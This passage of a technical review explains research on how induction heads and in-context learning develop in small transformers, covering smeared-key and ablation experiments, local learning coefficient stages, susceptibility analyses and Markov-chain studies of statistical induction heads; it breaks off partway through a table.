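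For example, suppose a head that has learned s = 0.1 processes the sequence "a b c a b", and the query from the final "b" has a match of 10 with an ordinary key for "b" and 0 with any other key. Position 3 holds "c", but nine-tenths of its new key comes from the "b" before it, so its match with the query is 9. Positions 2 and 5 hold "b", but their own tokens contribute only a tenth of their keys, so each has a match of 1. The other two positions have a match of 0. After softmax, position 3 receives 99.9 percent of the attention. The head then copies "c", the correct continuation, without help from any other head.

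If induction heads drive the improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should also improve, and deeper models might improve earlier than usual. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. Olsson and colleagues trained each smeared-key model alongside an ordinary model with otherwise identical settings. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change and acquired in-context learning, which its ordinary counterpart never did. The two-layer model went through the change earlier than its counterpart. The paper's main text extends this result to "larger" models, but it presents only one- and two-layer smeared-key models, so the evidence for large models is weak.

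Barez and colleagues explain why this experiment can support a claim about how in-context learning develops that removing heads from a trained model cannot. If a trained model loses an ability when it loses a head, the model needs that head at that checkpoint, but the ability could have developed through another mechanism and come to depend on the head later. The smeared keys change whether and when induction can form, and in-context learning changed with it. The one-layer result also weakens the common-cause explanation for small models, because a model with one attention layer cannot pass information between heads in different layers, yet it still went through the change.

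The intervention does not perfectly isolate induction, because smeared keys let a head choose positions by the preceding token even for purposes that do not involve repetition. For example, a head could attend to any word that follows "Mr", whatever the current token is. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms. Other researchers have since run a more specific test, in which they trained a model without rewarding it for copying.

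*KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) proposes a similar modification to improve language models. The design mixes each position's values as well as its keys with those of the previous position, so that models can learn induction more easily. It adds only four learned parameters per head.

### Removing induction heads from trained models

Olsson and colleagues nevertheless considered ablation their strongest evidence, since it directly tests which parts of a trained model produce in-context learning. They removed heads from the small models one at a time, at every checkpoint, in more than 50,000 ablations. For each, they ran the complete model and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention weights fixed at their saved values. Fixing the weights separates a head's contribution to later predictions from its influence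 on where later heads attend, so removing a previous-token head leaves the induction head's attention intact.

Induction heads appeared to produce almost all in-context learning in the small attention-only models from the start of the phase change until the end of training. Removing an induction head also changed the model's predictions in roughly the opposite direction to the phase change. There were a few exceptions. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing a head that was not an induction head had a similar effect on predictions, and in the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head increased in-context learning, as measured by the in-context learning score.

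The results for models with MLPs are harder to interpret. An MLP may depend on two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing them one at a time would understate their importance. Removing a head might also disrupt an MLP by giving it unusual inputs, even if the head had no meaningful role. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) raises the same concern about setting a head's output to zero, which produces activations that the model never encountered in training. As a check, it suggests replacing the output with an average value or with the head's output on another input.

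Redundancy among heads matters in GPT-2 small. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much of the model's ability to copy from context disappears when groups of heads stop responding to the input. Disabling five heads identified as induction heads by their behaviour removed 60.8 percent of this ability. Disabling a group of 30 heads identified from the weights removed 94.7 percent, although many of them had almost no effect individually. The median for comparable random groups was 1.9 percent. Tests of single heads can therefore miss a substantial part of the copying mechanism. These figures cover only copying, so they do not show how much the model's in-context learning in general depends on those heads.

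### The gap between small and large models

Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, partly because of the computing cost, so their evidence for these models is mainly correlational. They also looked for induction heads that do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.94 for prefix matching on random tokens, and also matched words by category in an artificial text. Each line of the text paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories. After "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, about 65 percent of its attention went to correct positions. This makes the broad form of the hypothesis plausible, but a few such heads are not enough to show that induction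 accounts for most in-context learning.

The mechanism behind in-context learning could change even while the score stays at −0.4. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling as training continues, and a further gain of 0.4 nats is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss. New mechanisms may supply some of that gain. Olsson and colleagues were therefore more confident that induction heads account for most in-context learning just after the phase change than at the end of training.

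Later ablations of large models have given mixed results, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in loss at later token positions. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, which is performing a task after seeing several examples in the prompt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed a small share of the induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32 percent, and the models gained little from examples on language tasks.

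Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argue that such results may overstate the role of induction. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task demonstrated by the examples in the prompt. Heads that score highly on one measure tend to score fairly highly on the other, so removing induction heads can also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. They therefore removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. By contrast, removing function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads caused a large drop.

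The results were different for the in-context learning score, the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads weakened the score more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore stronger for the general use of context than for few-shot learning. However, having a larger effect than one other type of head does not establish that induction heads produce most in-context learning. In the smallest models, removing either type of head did not affect the score much more than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong effects in Olsson and colleagues' small models. The two studies differ in which heads they removed and how.

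### How sudden the change is

How sudden the change looks depends partly on the length of training. The small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, so a window from 2.5 to 5 billion covers a quarter of the run. In a model trained on 300 billion tokens, the same window would cover less than 1 percent of the run and look almost like a vertical step. On a logarithmic axis, it would be as wide as the interval from 50 to 100 billion, because each is a doubling.

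The spacing of checkpoints also matters. The small models have a checkpoint about every 50 million tokens, or roughly 50 within the window, enough to show a brief but continuous rise. Most of the full-scale models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) has the same problem with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The strongest induction head's attention to the correct token was 3.9 times a baseline level at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 times at 6.3 billion. Xu's record of this head has no checkpoint in between, so it fits a sudden jump and a steady rise equally well. In a separate measurement at about 2.1 billion tokens, the model's highest-scoring head was already at 125 times the baseline, so much of the growth may have come early in that gap.

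Some abrupt changes also come from the choice of metric. Barez and colleagues note that accuracy, for example, can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. This cannot fully explain the phase change, because loss and attention are continuous measures, but even a continuous measure can make an underlying change look more abrupt than it was. Suppose a head chooses among 100 positions, and its attention logit for the correct one grows steadily from 0 while the other logits stay at 0. Because softmax is exponential, attention to the correct position rises only from 1 to 7 percent as the logit grows from 0 to 2, then from 7 to 92 percent as it grows from 2 to 7. The prefix-matching score can therefore rise sharply even if the weights grow more steadily.

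Gradual changes in several heads can also combine into a sudden change in performance. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a transformer that had to choose the correct label from examples in its context. At first it guessed between the two labels present, then its loss dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction circuits formed. Barez and colleagues cite this work as evidence that many heads had been developing induction gradually and that their combined effect produced the sharp transition.

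The relevant training examples need not appear suddenly either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that the heads' induction scores jumped even though the examples that most promoted induction were spread evenly over training. Examples from earlier or later in training also promoted induction when substituted into the period of the jump, and masking 95 percent of the samples in that period did not stop induction from developing.

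## One small language model followed from bigrams to induction

Hoogland and colleagues tracked n-gram prediction and induction head formation in a single training run. Their model has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters, much like Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models.

They trained it for 50,000 steps on a filtered part of The Pile. Each step used 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 5 billion tokens. Most of the analysis uses a checkpoint from every 100th step, about five times as fine-grained as Olsson and colleagues' record of their small models. The learning rate stayed constant, so changes in it can't explain when the stages begin.

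Two design choices affect the results. The tokenizer has only 5,000 tokens, a tenth as many as GPT-2's, so it breaks many ordinary words into pieces ("Linux" becomes "L", "in", "ux"). The model also adds positional information only to queries and keys, not to the residual stream, so a head can use position to decide where to attend but cannot directly copy a position for a later head to use. This makes the model unlikely to form the position-based induction circuit that GPT-2 seems to have.

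### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues divided the run into stages using the local learning coefficient, a general measure of complexity, rather than bigram or attention scores. They then checked whether those scores changed at the stage boundaries. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed.

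Suppose the loss has a local minimum at the weights w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m − 1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient, m is a second geometric quantity and c is a constant. When m = 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. The coefficient is therefore the number of extra bits needed to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

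If the loss rises as w² for a single weight w, the permitted range is 2√ε wide. Halving ε divides that width by √2, so the weight contributes 1/2 to λ. A steeper curve such as 100w² has a narrower range, but halving ε still divides its width by √2, so the contribution is still 1/2. If the loss rises as w⁴, the curve is flatter at the bottom and the weight contributes only 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. For three weights, a loss of w₁² + w₂² + w₃² gives λ = 3/2, while w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ gives λ = 1.

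The coefficient thus resembles a count of the parameters the model actually uses. When it is low, many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, a property Hoogland and colleagues call degeneracy.

Nobody can compute this volume directly for 3 million weights, so the researchers estimate λ by disturbing the weights at random and measuring how much the loss rises:

estimated λ = nβ · (average of ℓ(w) over the sampled weights − ℓ(w*)).

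Here ℓ is the loss on a set of texts, and the samples w come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ · ℓ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term in the exponent favours weights with a low loss, and the second keeps the samples close to the checkpoint. nβ and γ set the strengths of the two terms. To draw the samples, a program starts at the checkpoint and takes repeated steps that combine the gradient, the pull back towards w* and random noise. If the loss is flat in many directions around the checkpoint, the program easily finds other weights with a low loss, and the estimate is low. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. The estimates took about 200 hours on one GPU, compared with about 6 hours to train the model.

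The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is not at one, so the sampling steps could move towards lower loss. The estimates are stable when the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues consider it an open problem why the method works away from a minimum. The shape of the curve over training is therefore more trustworthy than its exact values.

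### How plateaus mark the stages

The stage boundaries are the points where the complexity curve levels off. The reason for this choice is an analogy with Bayesian inference, in which a statistician with n examples favours the region of weights with the lowest free energy, approximately

F = n · ℓ(w*) + λ · ln n.

Suppose one region's loss is 0.02 nats lower than another's, but its coefficient is 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, the better fit lowers F by 20 and the extra complexity raises it by 69, so the simpler region is preferred. With 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers F by 200 and the extra complexity raises it by 92, so the more complex region is preferred. As the data grow, the preferred solution can jump from one region to another, with a stable period between jumps. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and Hoogland and colleagues use the formula only to motivate their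 method.

They smooth the curve of estimates and calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is within a set tolerance. The result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance, but once these are fixed, finding the boundaries requires no further judgement. This procedure divides the run into five stages.

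| Stage | Steps | Tokens read by the end | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 0–900 | 0.09 billion | predictions approach the corpus bigram table |
| N-gram | 900–6,500 | 0.67 billion | common n-grams improve and position becomes useful |
| Previous-token | 6,500–8,500 | 0.87 billion | previous-token heads begin to form and complexity falls |
| Induction | 8,500–17,000 | 1.7 billion | induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
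| Final | 17,000–50,000 | 5.1 billion | none found |

### From bigrams to induction heads

The bigram score reached its minimum at about step 900, when it was 0.3 nats above its lowest possible value, the entropy of the bigram table. This means the geometric mean of the model's probabilities was about three-quarters of the table's. The small vocabulary probably helped, because it makes each bigram more frequent. Hoogland and colleagues think this may be why the plateau at the end of the stage is so prominent.

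From step 900, the model rapidly improved on common sequences of three and four tokens. The researchers chose these sequences by splitting entries from GPT-2's full vocabulary with the smaller tokenizer, so each "common n-gram" is a string frequent enough to be a single token in GPT-2, usually a word or part of one. Typical improvements were on "S/up/reme" and "dat/ab/ase". The score measures how well the model learned to spell frequent words more than how well it learned phrases.

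Spelling in this way requires information about position, because without it a head cannot easily tell whether "S" came two tokens ago or 500. Hoogland and colleagues set the position vectors to zero at each checkpoint and found almost no effect on the loss before step 900 and a growing effect afterwards. By step 6,400, a single direction accounted for 94.2 percent of the variation among the 1,024 position vectors, compared with about 61 percent for a random walk. The vectors therefore lay close to a line, possibly a curved one, and this arrangement makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

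Two heads in the first layer then began to attend more strongly to the previous token, and their scores rose from step 6,500 to step 17,000. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000, the prefix-matching scores of two second-layer heads rose and the in-context learning score fell. The first-layer heads were therefore still developing while the induction heads formed.

After step 17,000, no measurement changed in a way that would explain another stage. The last part of training might contain further stages, but the complexity estimates there are too noisy to establish this.

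### The circuit's heads begin to connect during the n-gram stage

The attention scores suggest that the induction circuit began to form at about step 6,500. The weights indicate an earlier start. Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly each second-layer head's keys depend on each first-layer head's output, using

composition score = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖).

W_OV holds the first-layer head's output-value weights, W_QK holds the second-layer head's query-key weights, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the second-layer head reads from the same directions in the residual stream that the first-layer head writes to. It depends only on the weights, so it can reveal a connection that does not yet visibly affect attention.

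The heads that later became previous-token and induction heads began to compose during the n-gram stage. *Embryology of a Language Model* reports that their composition increased gradually from about step 2,000 and faster from about step 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the induction circuit appear before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. This is clearest for the induction heads. They also report that some first-layer heads attended slightly more to the previous token during the n-gram stage.

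A prefix-matching curve that jumps at step 8,500 can therefore follow several thousand steps of preparation. It is less clear what the early connection did, because a composition score shows that one head can read another's output but not what information passes between them. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reports that at step 8,500 of the same run, the heads that later became previous-token and induction heads were still helping to predict simple n-grams. The early connection may have helped with n-gram prediction before the induction circuit used it.

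### The fall in complexity before induction

Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the estimated complexity fell, even though the model was starting to form a new circuit. Many theories of staged learning describe only increases, in which a network reaches a lower loss by becoming more complex. The free-energy formula also allows decreases, because a region with the same loss and a smaller λ has a lower F, but it does not explain why the decrease happened at this point.

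Hoogland and colleagues saw larger falls in another transformer, which learned to infer a linear function from examples in its context. Many weights in its normalisation layers shrank towards zero, so the weights they multiply stopped affecting the output. The researchers found no comparable explanation for the fall in the language model, and suggest only that it may involve interactions between heads.

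Wang and colleagues hypothesize more specifically that heads lose some of their information about simple n-grams as they begin to combine to predict more complex patterns. To test this, they estimated each head's complexity again, but measured the loss against the predictions of a one-layer transformer instead of real text. The new estimates reflect only a head's information about patterns simple enough for one layer. Early in training, the new estimates tracked the ordinary ones, but from around the previous-token stage they fell relative to them. This fits the hypothesis, but does not establish that losing this information caused the fall in the whole model's complexity.

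The fall is also less reliable than the rest of the curve. When Wang and colleagues slightly changed the estimator's settings, the fall flattened out on many kinds of text and moved to between steps 5,500 and 8,000 on others. They also tracked the Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature of the loss in all directions. It changed near steps 900 and 8,500 but showed no boundary at step 6,500.

### Other runs and a one-layer model

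Hoogland and colleagues trained the model with five random seeds, which varied the starting weights and the order of the training texts. The complexity curve showed the first four stages in every run, and in three runs it divided the final stage further. Wang and colleagues compared the original run with three others and report that some had no stage in which the full model's complexity fell. The results may conflict because the two studies used different estimator settings, which also changed the fall in the original run.

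The circuit also varied between runs. Two of Wang and colleagues' four runs developed two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while the other two developed only one of each. All four runs had one head that attends mainly to the current token.

Hoogland and colleagues report loss and complexity curves for the repeated runs, but not the bigram, n-gram and attention scores. So the evidence that the boundaries match changes in those scores comes mainly from one run.

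The bigram score of a one-layer model reached its minimum at step 900, as the two-layer model's did, and the one-layer model began to use position and improve on common n-grams at the same checkpoint. This suggests that the early stages do not depend on a second layer. But step 900 was the second boundary in the one-layer model's complexity curve, because the complexity estimate had already risen and then fallen between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate why. A boundary in the curve therefore need not correspond to a known change in behaviour.

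The one-layer model's complexity fell just before a noticeable bump in its loss. Olsson and colleagues saw no bump in their one-layer models, but this change came so early in training that their more widely spaced checkpoints could easily have missed it.

Hoogland and colleagues deny that the stages are universal. They call their results case studies and expect that other architectures, training texts or settings could produce different stages. Their language model had no MLPs and an unusually small vocabulary.

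Their wider claim about complexity has also become more cautious. The first version of the study, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), stated that in-context learning emerges "in discrete developmental stages". The title of a later version said that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), replaces "drives" with "and" in its title and claims only "suggestive evidence" of a link in its abstract. The weaker claim fits the experiment better, since nobody changed the complexity to see whether the stages changed with it.

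### What each attention head learned

The coefficient of the whole model cannot show which heads are changing, so Wang and colleagues refined it in two ways. The weight-refined version disturbs only one head's weights, which gives a complexity estimate for that head. The data-refined version measures the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code, to show how much the model or a head has learned about it.

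They also classified every head by an independent method. They replaced a head's output with its average value, found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most, and checked which patterns those tokens completed. By the end of training, the 16 heads fell into the following groups.

| Type of head | First layer | Second layer | Examples of what the heads help to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 4 | 4 | "Chamber of Commerce", "prevent … from", "years ago" |
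| Bracket-matching | 1 | 2 | closing brackets and quotation marks, "neither … nor" |
| Previous-token | 2 | 0 | repeated sequences, through the induction heads |
| Current-token | 1 | 0 | unclear |
| Induction | 0 | 2 | repeated sequences |

The labels are approximate because each head is assigned to the group that explains the most of its tokens, even if many remain unexplained. The automatic test recognised 98 percent of the tokens for one bracket-matching head but only 23 percent for another, which Wang and colleagues then checked by hand.

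The complexity curves of the heads were similar at first and then diverged. When a clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head. N-gram heads finished with high complexity, which tended to be higher in heads that had memorised more patterns. Induction heads finished with lower complexity. This makes sense because a list of phrases takes a lot of information to specify, whereas an induction head follows one short rule that works for any tokens.

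The two induction heads had nearly identical complexity on ordinary text, but one had much higher complexity on code. Removing that head hurt prediction most on repeated patterns containing punctuation and special characters. It also formed several thousand steps after the other, which Wang and colleagues confirmed by removing each head in turn and tracking the in-context learning score that remained. The induction stage therefore includes at least two developments, which appear as one in the curve for the whole model.

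The head-by-head record also shows that n-gram knowledge kept moving between heads long after the n-gram stage, including during the final stage, for which Hoogland and colleagues had found no explanation. At step 8,500, a first-layer head predicted "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head that had earlier played no apparent part in this prediction had taken it over, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only inside words such as "Santiago". Some heads that first held n-gram knowledge took on other functions. The first-layer bracket-matching head, for example, had started by completing words such as "transactions".

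Wang and colleagues connect this movement to a second circuit, in which first-layer n-gram heads pass information to n-gram and bracket-matching heads in the second layer. To test this, they blocked the first-layer heads' input to one second-layer bracket-matching head, while leaving their other effects intact. By the end of training, blocking this input raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones, so the second-layer head seems to depend on the first-layer heads only for the harder, nested case.

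The composition scores of this circuit rose during the induction stage, so at least one other connection between the layers strengthened while the induction heads formed. This is relevant to the common-cause explanation of the phase change. However, the circuit is only known to handle memorised phrases and brackets, and Wang and colleagues do not show that it contributes to the improvement in the in-context learning score.

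### The embryology study

The refined coefficient measures how much a head has learned about a kind of text, but not whether the head makes a particular token more or less likely. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, developed a related measure, the susceptibility, that does this for each token in its context. It again uses randomly disturbed weights:

susceptibility = −Cov[φ, ℓ(x, y) − L].

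φ is the rise in overall loss caused by changes to one head's weights, ℓ(x, y) is the loss on token y after context x, and L is the overall loss. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The susceptibility is negative if the changes that make the head worse overall also make y less likely, in which case the head appears to support predicting y. It is positive if those changes make y more likely, in which case the head appears to work against that prediction. The susceptibility also approximates how much the head's refined coefficient would change if y became slightly more common after x.

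For a model with 16 heads, each token in context has 16 susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues used principal component analysis on each layer separately to find the main ways these vary across tokens. The largest component explains more than 95 percent of the variance. All heads respond alike in it, and it mostly reflects where words begin and end. The next component separates repeated sequences from word endings. In all four runs they examined, it also separated the previous-token, current-token and induction heads from the rest, without any attention scores as input. But this component, from which the method identifies the circuit, explains less than 2 percent of the variance in each layer. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), a follow-up, describes the approach as established only for "very small language models".

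*Embryology of a Language Model* applies the measure throughout training. It counts a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first in at most 5 percent of cases in the corpus, so that bigram statistics give little help in predicting it. The average susceptibilities for these patterns began to change slowly at about step 2,000, then rapidly shortly before step 10,000. The early change coincides with the first rise in the composition scores, which are computed directly from the weights. The agreement between these two different measurements makes it more likely that the circuit started to develop during the n-gram stage.

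The study takes its name from pictures of this process. The UMAP algorithm places tokens with similar susceptibilities close together on a plane. At step 900 the tokens form a long, thin shape in which different kinds are mixed. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 the shape thickens as induction patterns gather on one side and word endings on the other. UMAP can distort distances, but the thickening also appears in the original data, where the share of variance along the second principal component rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent among induction patterns.

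The pictures also contain a structure that nobody had looked for, a "spacing fin" made of spaces, tabs and line breaks that follow other such tokens. The number of preceding spacing tokens increases towards the fin's outer edge, sometimes reaching several hundred. This suggests that the model tells these tokens apart by roughly counting the spacing tokens before them. Spacing tokens began to separate from the others at about step 1,000, and by step 9,000 those that would make up the fin formed a distinct cluster. The structure developed alongside the n-gram and previous-token stages, but none of the scores that Hoogland and colleagues used would have detected it.

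The fin seems to involve many heads, and the study does not explain how these heads do the counting. All four runs developed a fin, but in two of them it never separated from the main body. Its prominence probably depends on the tokenizer, which often treats the space between two words as a separate token. The training data also matter. *Patterning* (2026), which speeds up or delays the induction circuit by reweighting training text, also stunted the fin's growth by changing the data.

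## Learning Markov chains from context: unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams

A language model learns corpus statistics and in-context statistics in the same training run, which makes them hard to study separately. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) isolated the learning of in-context statistics by training small transformers on sequences from random Markov chains.

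Most of their chains have two or three symbols. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each next symbol after each current one. For every training sequence, a program draws a new table, with all possible sets of probabilities equally likely, and generates 100 tokens from it. Memorising one table therefore doesn't help predict the next sequence. To predict well, the model must estimate the current table from earlier tokens in the same sequence.

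### Two ways to count the same sequence

Suppose the symbols are A and B, and the model has read

A B A A B A B B A.

An in-context unigram rule counts every token, which gives five As and four Bs. An in-context bigram rule counts only the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token, A. The four earlier As were followed by B, A, B and B.

With so few observations, raw frequencies are unreliable. Add-one smoothing adds one imaginary observation of each symbol to the counts:

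unigram probability of B = (4 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 5/11,

bigram probability of B = (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 4/6.

This is essentially the best possible estimate for bigrams, because the program makes all sets of transition probabilities equally likely. It is only an approximation for unigrams, because choosing transition probabilities this way does not make all long-run symbol frequencies equally likely.

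| Rule | Probability of B | Loss if B follows | Loss if A follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| In-context unigrams | 5/11 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| In-context bigrams | 4/6 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

The unigram rule predicts that A is more likely to come next, while the bigram rule predicts B. If the next symbol is B, the bigram rule's loss is about half the unigram rule's. Either rule can have the lower loss on a single token, but if B follows A two-thirds of the time in this chain, the average loss after A is 0.64 nats for the bigram rule and 0.73 for the unigram rule. The unigram rule does worse than a uniform guess here, but it does better than one on average across chains because many chains produce one symbol more often than the other.

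### Statistical induction heads

Attention heads can count in this way because they average over the positions they attend to. If a head attends equally to all nine positions and copies the tokens there, B makes up 4/9 of its output, which is the unsmoothed unigram frequency. If it attends equally to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, the four that come just after an A, B makes up 3/4 of its output. Edelman and colleagues call this second kind of head a statistical induction head. Like the induction heads of language models, it relies on a previous-token head in the layer below, but it collects the whole distribution of earlier continuations. Edelman and colleagues also show that two attention layers with one head each are enough to compute these bigram frequencies.

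Trained heads also smooth their counts. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, describe two mechanisms, both of which can reproduce the 4/6 in the example. In one, the head gives some attention to positions that do not match. The tokens at positions 3, 6, 8 and 9 follow a B, and they are A, A, B and A. If each matching position receives five times as much attention as each of these, the probability of B is

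(5 · 3 + 1) / (5 · 4 + 4) = 16/24 = 4/6.

The other mechanism needs a special token at the start of every sequence, whose vector represents an even mixture of all the symbols. If the head gives this token twice as much attention as a single match, this adds one to the count of each symbol, exactly as add-one smoothing does.

D'Angelo and colleagues found both attention patterns in transformers trained on five-symbol chains in which each token depends on the previous two. Models trained without a start token spread some attention over partial matches. When there was a start token, the models used it to smooth their counts, but they still attended to partial matches that carried useful information. A fully formed statistical induction head may therefore keep using some evidence from shorter n-grams.

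### The stages of training

Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers and compared the models' predictions with those of the three rules throughout training. They measured the difference with KL divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct.

The models began by guessing uniformly. Their loss then dropped quickly to the level of the unigram rule, and their predictions closely resembled that rule's. The loss improved only slightly during a long plateau, then dropped sharply again, close to the optimum. During this second drop, the predictions moved from the unigram rule towards the bigram rule. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though at different times. Of the two sequence lengths tested with more symbols, only 200 tokens produced a distinct unigram stage, but a plateau preceded the final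 drop at both lengths.

At the start, both layers spread their attention evenly. By the end, each position in the first layer attended to the position before it, and the last position in the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes the unigram stage in more detail, using two-layer models with MLPs and chains of ten symbols. At that stage the first attention layer averaged almost evenly over the sequence, and the MLP above it turned the resulting frequencies into a prediction, with almost no influence from the current token. When the bigram stage began, the first layer's attention moved sharply to the previous token.

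One-layer models did not noticeably improve on the unigram rule, even when Edelman and colleagues trained them eight times as long, with and without MLPs and with two kinds of position encoding. The unigram rule needs only an average over all positions, whereas the bigram rule needs an induction circuit, which normally takes two layers.

Models also learn in stages when each token depends on the previous two. Edelman and colleagues gave their models three heads per layer and sequences of 200 tokens for this task. The models' predictions first resembled uniform guesses, then in-context unigrams, then bigrams, and finally trigrams. Models with a single head per layer did no better than bigrams.

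Extra heads help because the second layer must now match two tokens at once. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) construct a network for this purpose in which each first-layer head fetches the token at one particular distance. They also trained a simplified two-layer transformer on trigrams with five symbols. At first, both of its first-layer heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the bigram plateau, both attended to the previous token, so one of them was redundant. The second head then moved to the token two positions back, and the model became a trigram predictor.

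### Whether the unigram solution helps or delays

The order of the stages suggests that a model might need the unigram solution to find the bigram one. Edelman and colleagues tested this by varying the distribution of training chains with two symbols, A and B. At one end of the range, A and B have roughly equal chances of repeating, so both appear about equally often in the long run and their counts are almost useless for predicting the next symbol. At the other end, the next symbol hardly depends on the current one, so a model needs only unigram counts.

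Edelman and colleagues tested every model on the original mixture of chains. Models trained on chains with little unigram signal reached the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau. So a model can learn to count bigrams in context without first having a useful unigram solution. The researchers also conclude that the unigram solution may delay the bigram one.

The evidence for a delay is less direct, because the bigram signal grows along the same range as the unigram signal shrinks. In a two-symbol chain, the correlation between neighbouring tokens is

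λ = a + b − 1,

where a is the probability that A follows A, and b is the probability that B follows B. When the program draws a and b independently, as in the original task, λ² averages 1/6. When a and b are equal, it averages 1/3. In the chains where unigrams suffice, λ is always within about 0.2 of zero. Some of the faster learning could therefore come from a stronger relation between neighbours, and not from the absence of a distracting solution. A cleaner test would vary the unigram signal while holding the distribution of λ fixed.

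### Two gradient steps in a minimal model

To see why the unigram solution might come first, Edelman and colleagues analysed a much simpler model that keeps one component from each attention layer. Its score for symbol i as the next token is

score(i) = Σⱼ [xⱼ = i] · Σ_d v_d · W(x_p, xⱼ₋_d).

Here p is the current position and j runs over all positions up to p. The bracket is 1 if the token at position j is i, and 0 otherwise. The weights v_d correspond to the first layer and determine how much the token d positions before j counts. The table W corresponds to the second layer and determines how strongly the current token matches that earlier token.

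Both counting rules are special cases in which one v_d is 1 and the others are zero. If v₁ = 1 and W is 1 only for identical tokens, the model counts what followed earlier copies of the current token, so in the example above B scores 3 and A scores 1. If v₀ = 1 and W is 1 for every pair of tokens, the model counts all tokens, so B scores 4 and A scores 5.

Training starts with all v_d equal and all entries of W equal. For two-symbol chains, the first gradient step increases the entries of W for identical tokens about four times as much as the others, so the second layer starts to move towards the bigram solution. The step does not move the first layer towards that solution, because while all entries of W are equal, it makes no difference which token the first layer finds. Distances differ only in that long ones do not exist near the start of the sequence, so the gradient favours short distances,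 most of all the current position (v₀).

If the first step changes W only slightly, the model has a nearly uniform W and a preference for v₀, which together approximate the unigram solution. Once W favours identical tokens, the prediction depends on which token the first layer attends to. For long sequences, the second gradient step then makes v₁ the largest first-layer weight. The first layer can therefore learn to attend to the previous token only after the second layer has started to compare tokens.

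The same calculation makes an odd prediction, that the model should also come to favour looking back three or five tokens, although only the previous token is useful. The reason is easiest to see when A and B have the same chance of repeating. Tokens d positions apart then have correlation λ^d, and looking back d tokens helps if this has the same sign as λ, the correlation between neighbours. The benefit is therefore proportional to λ · λ^d. Take two chains with λ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5:

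| Distance d | λ · λ^d for λ = 0.5 | λ · λ^d for λ = −0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
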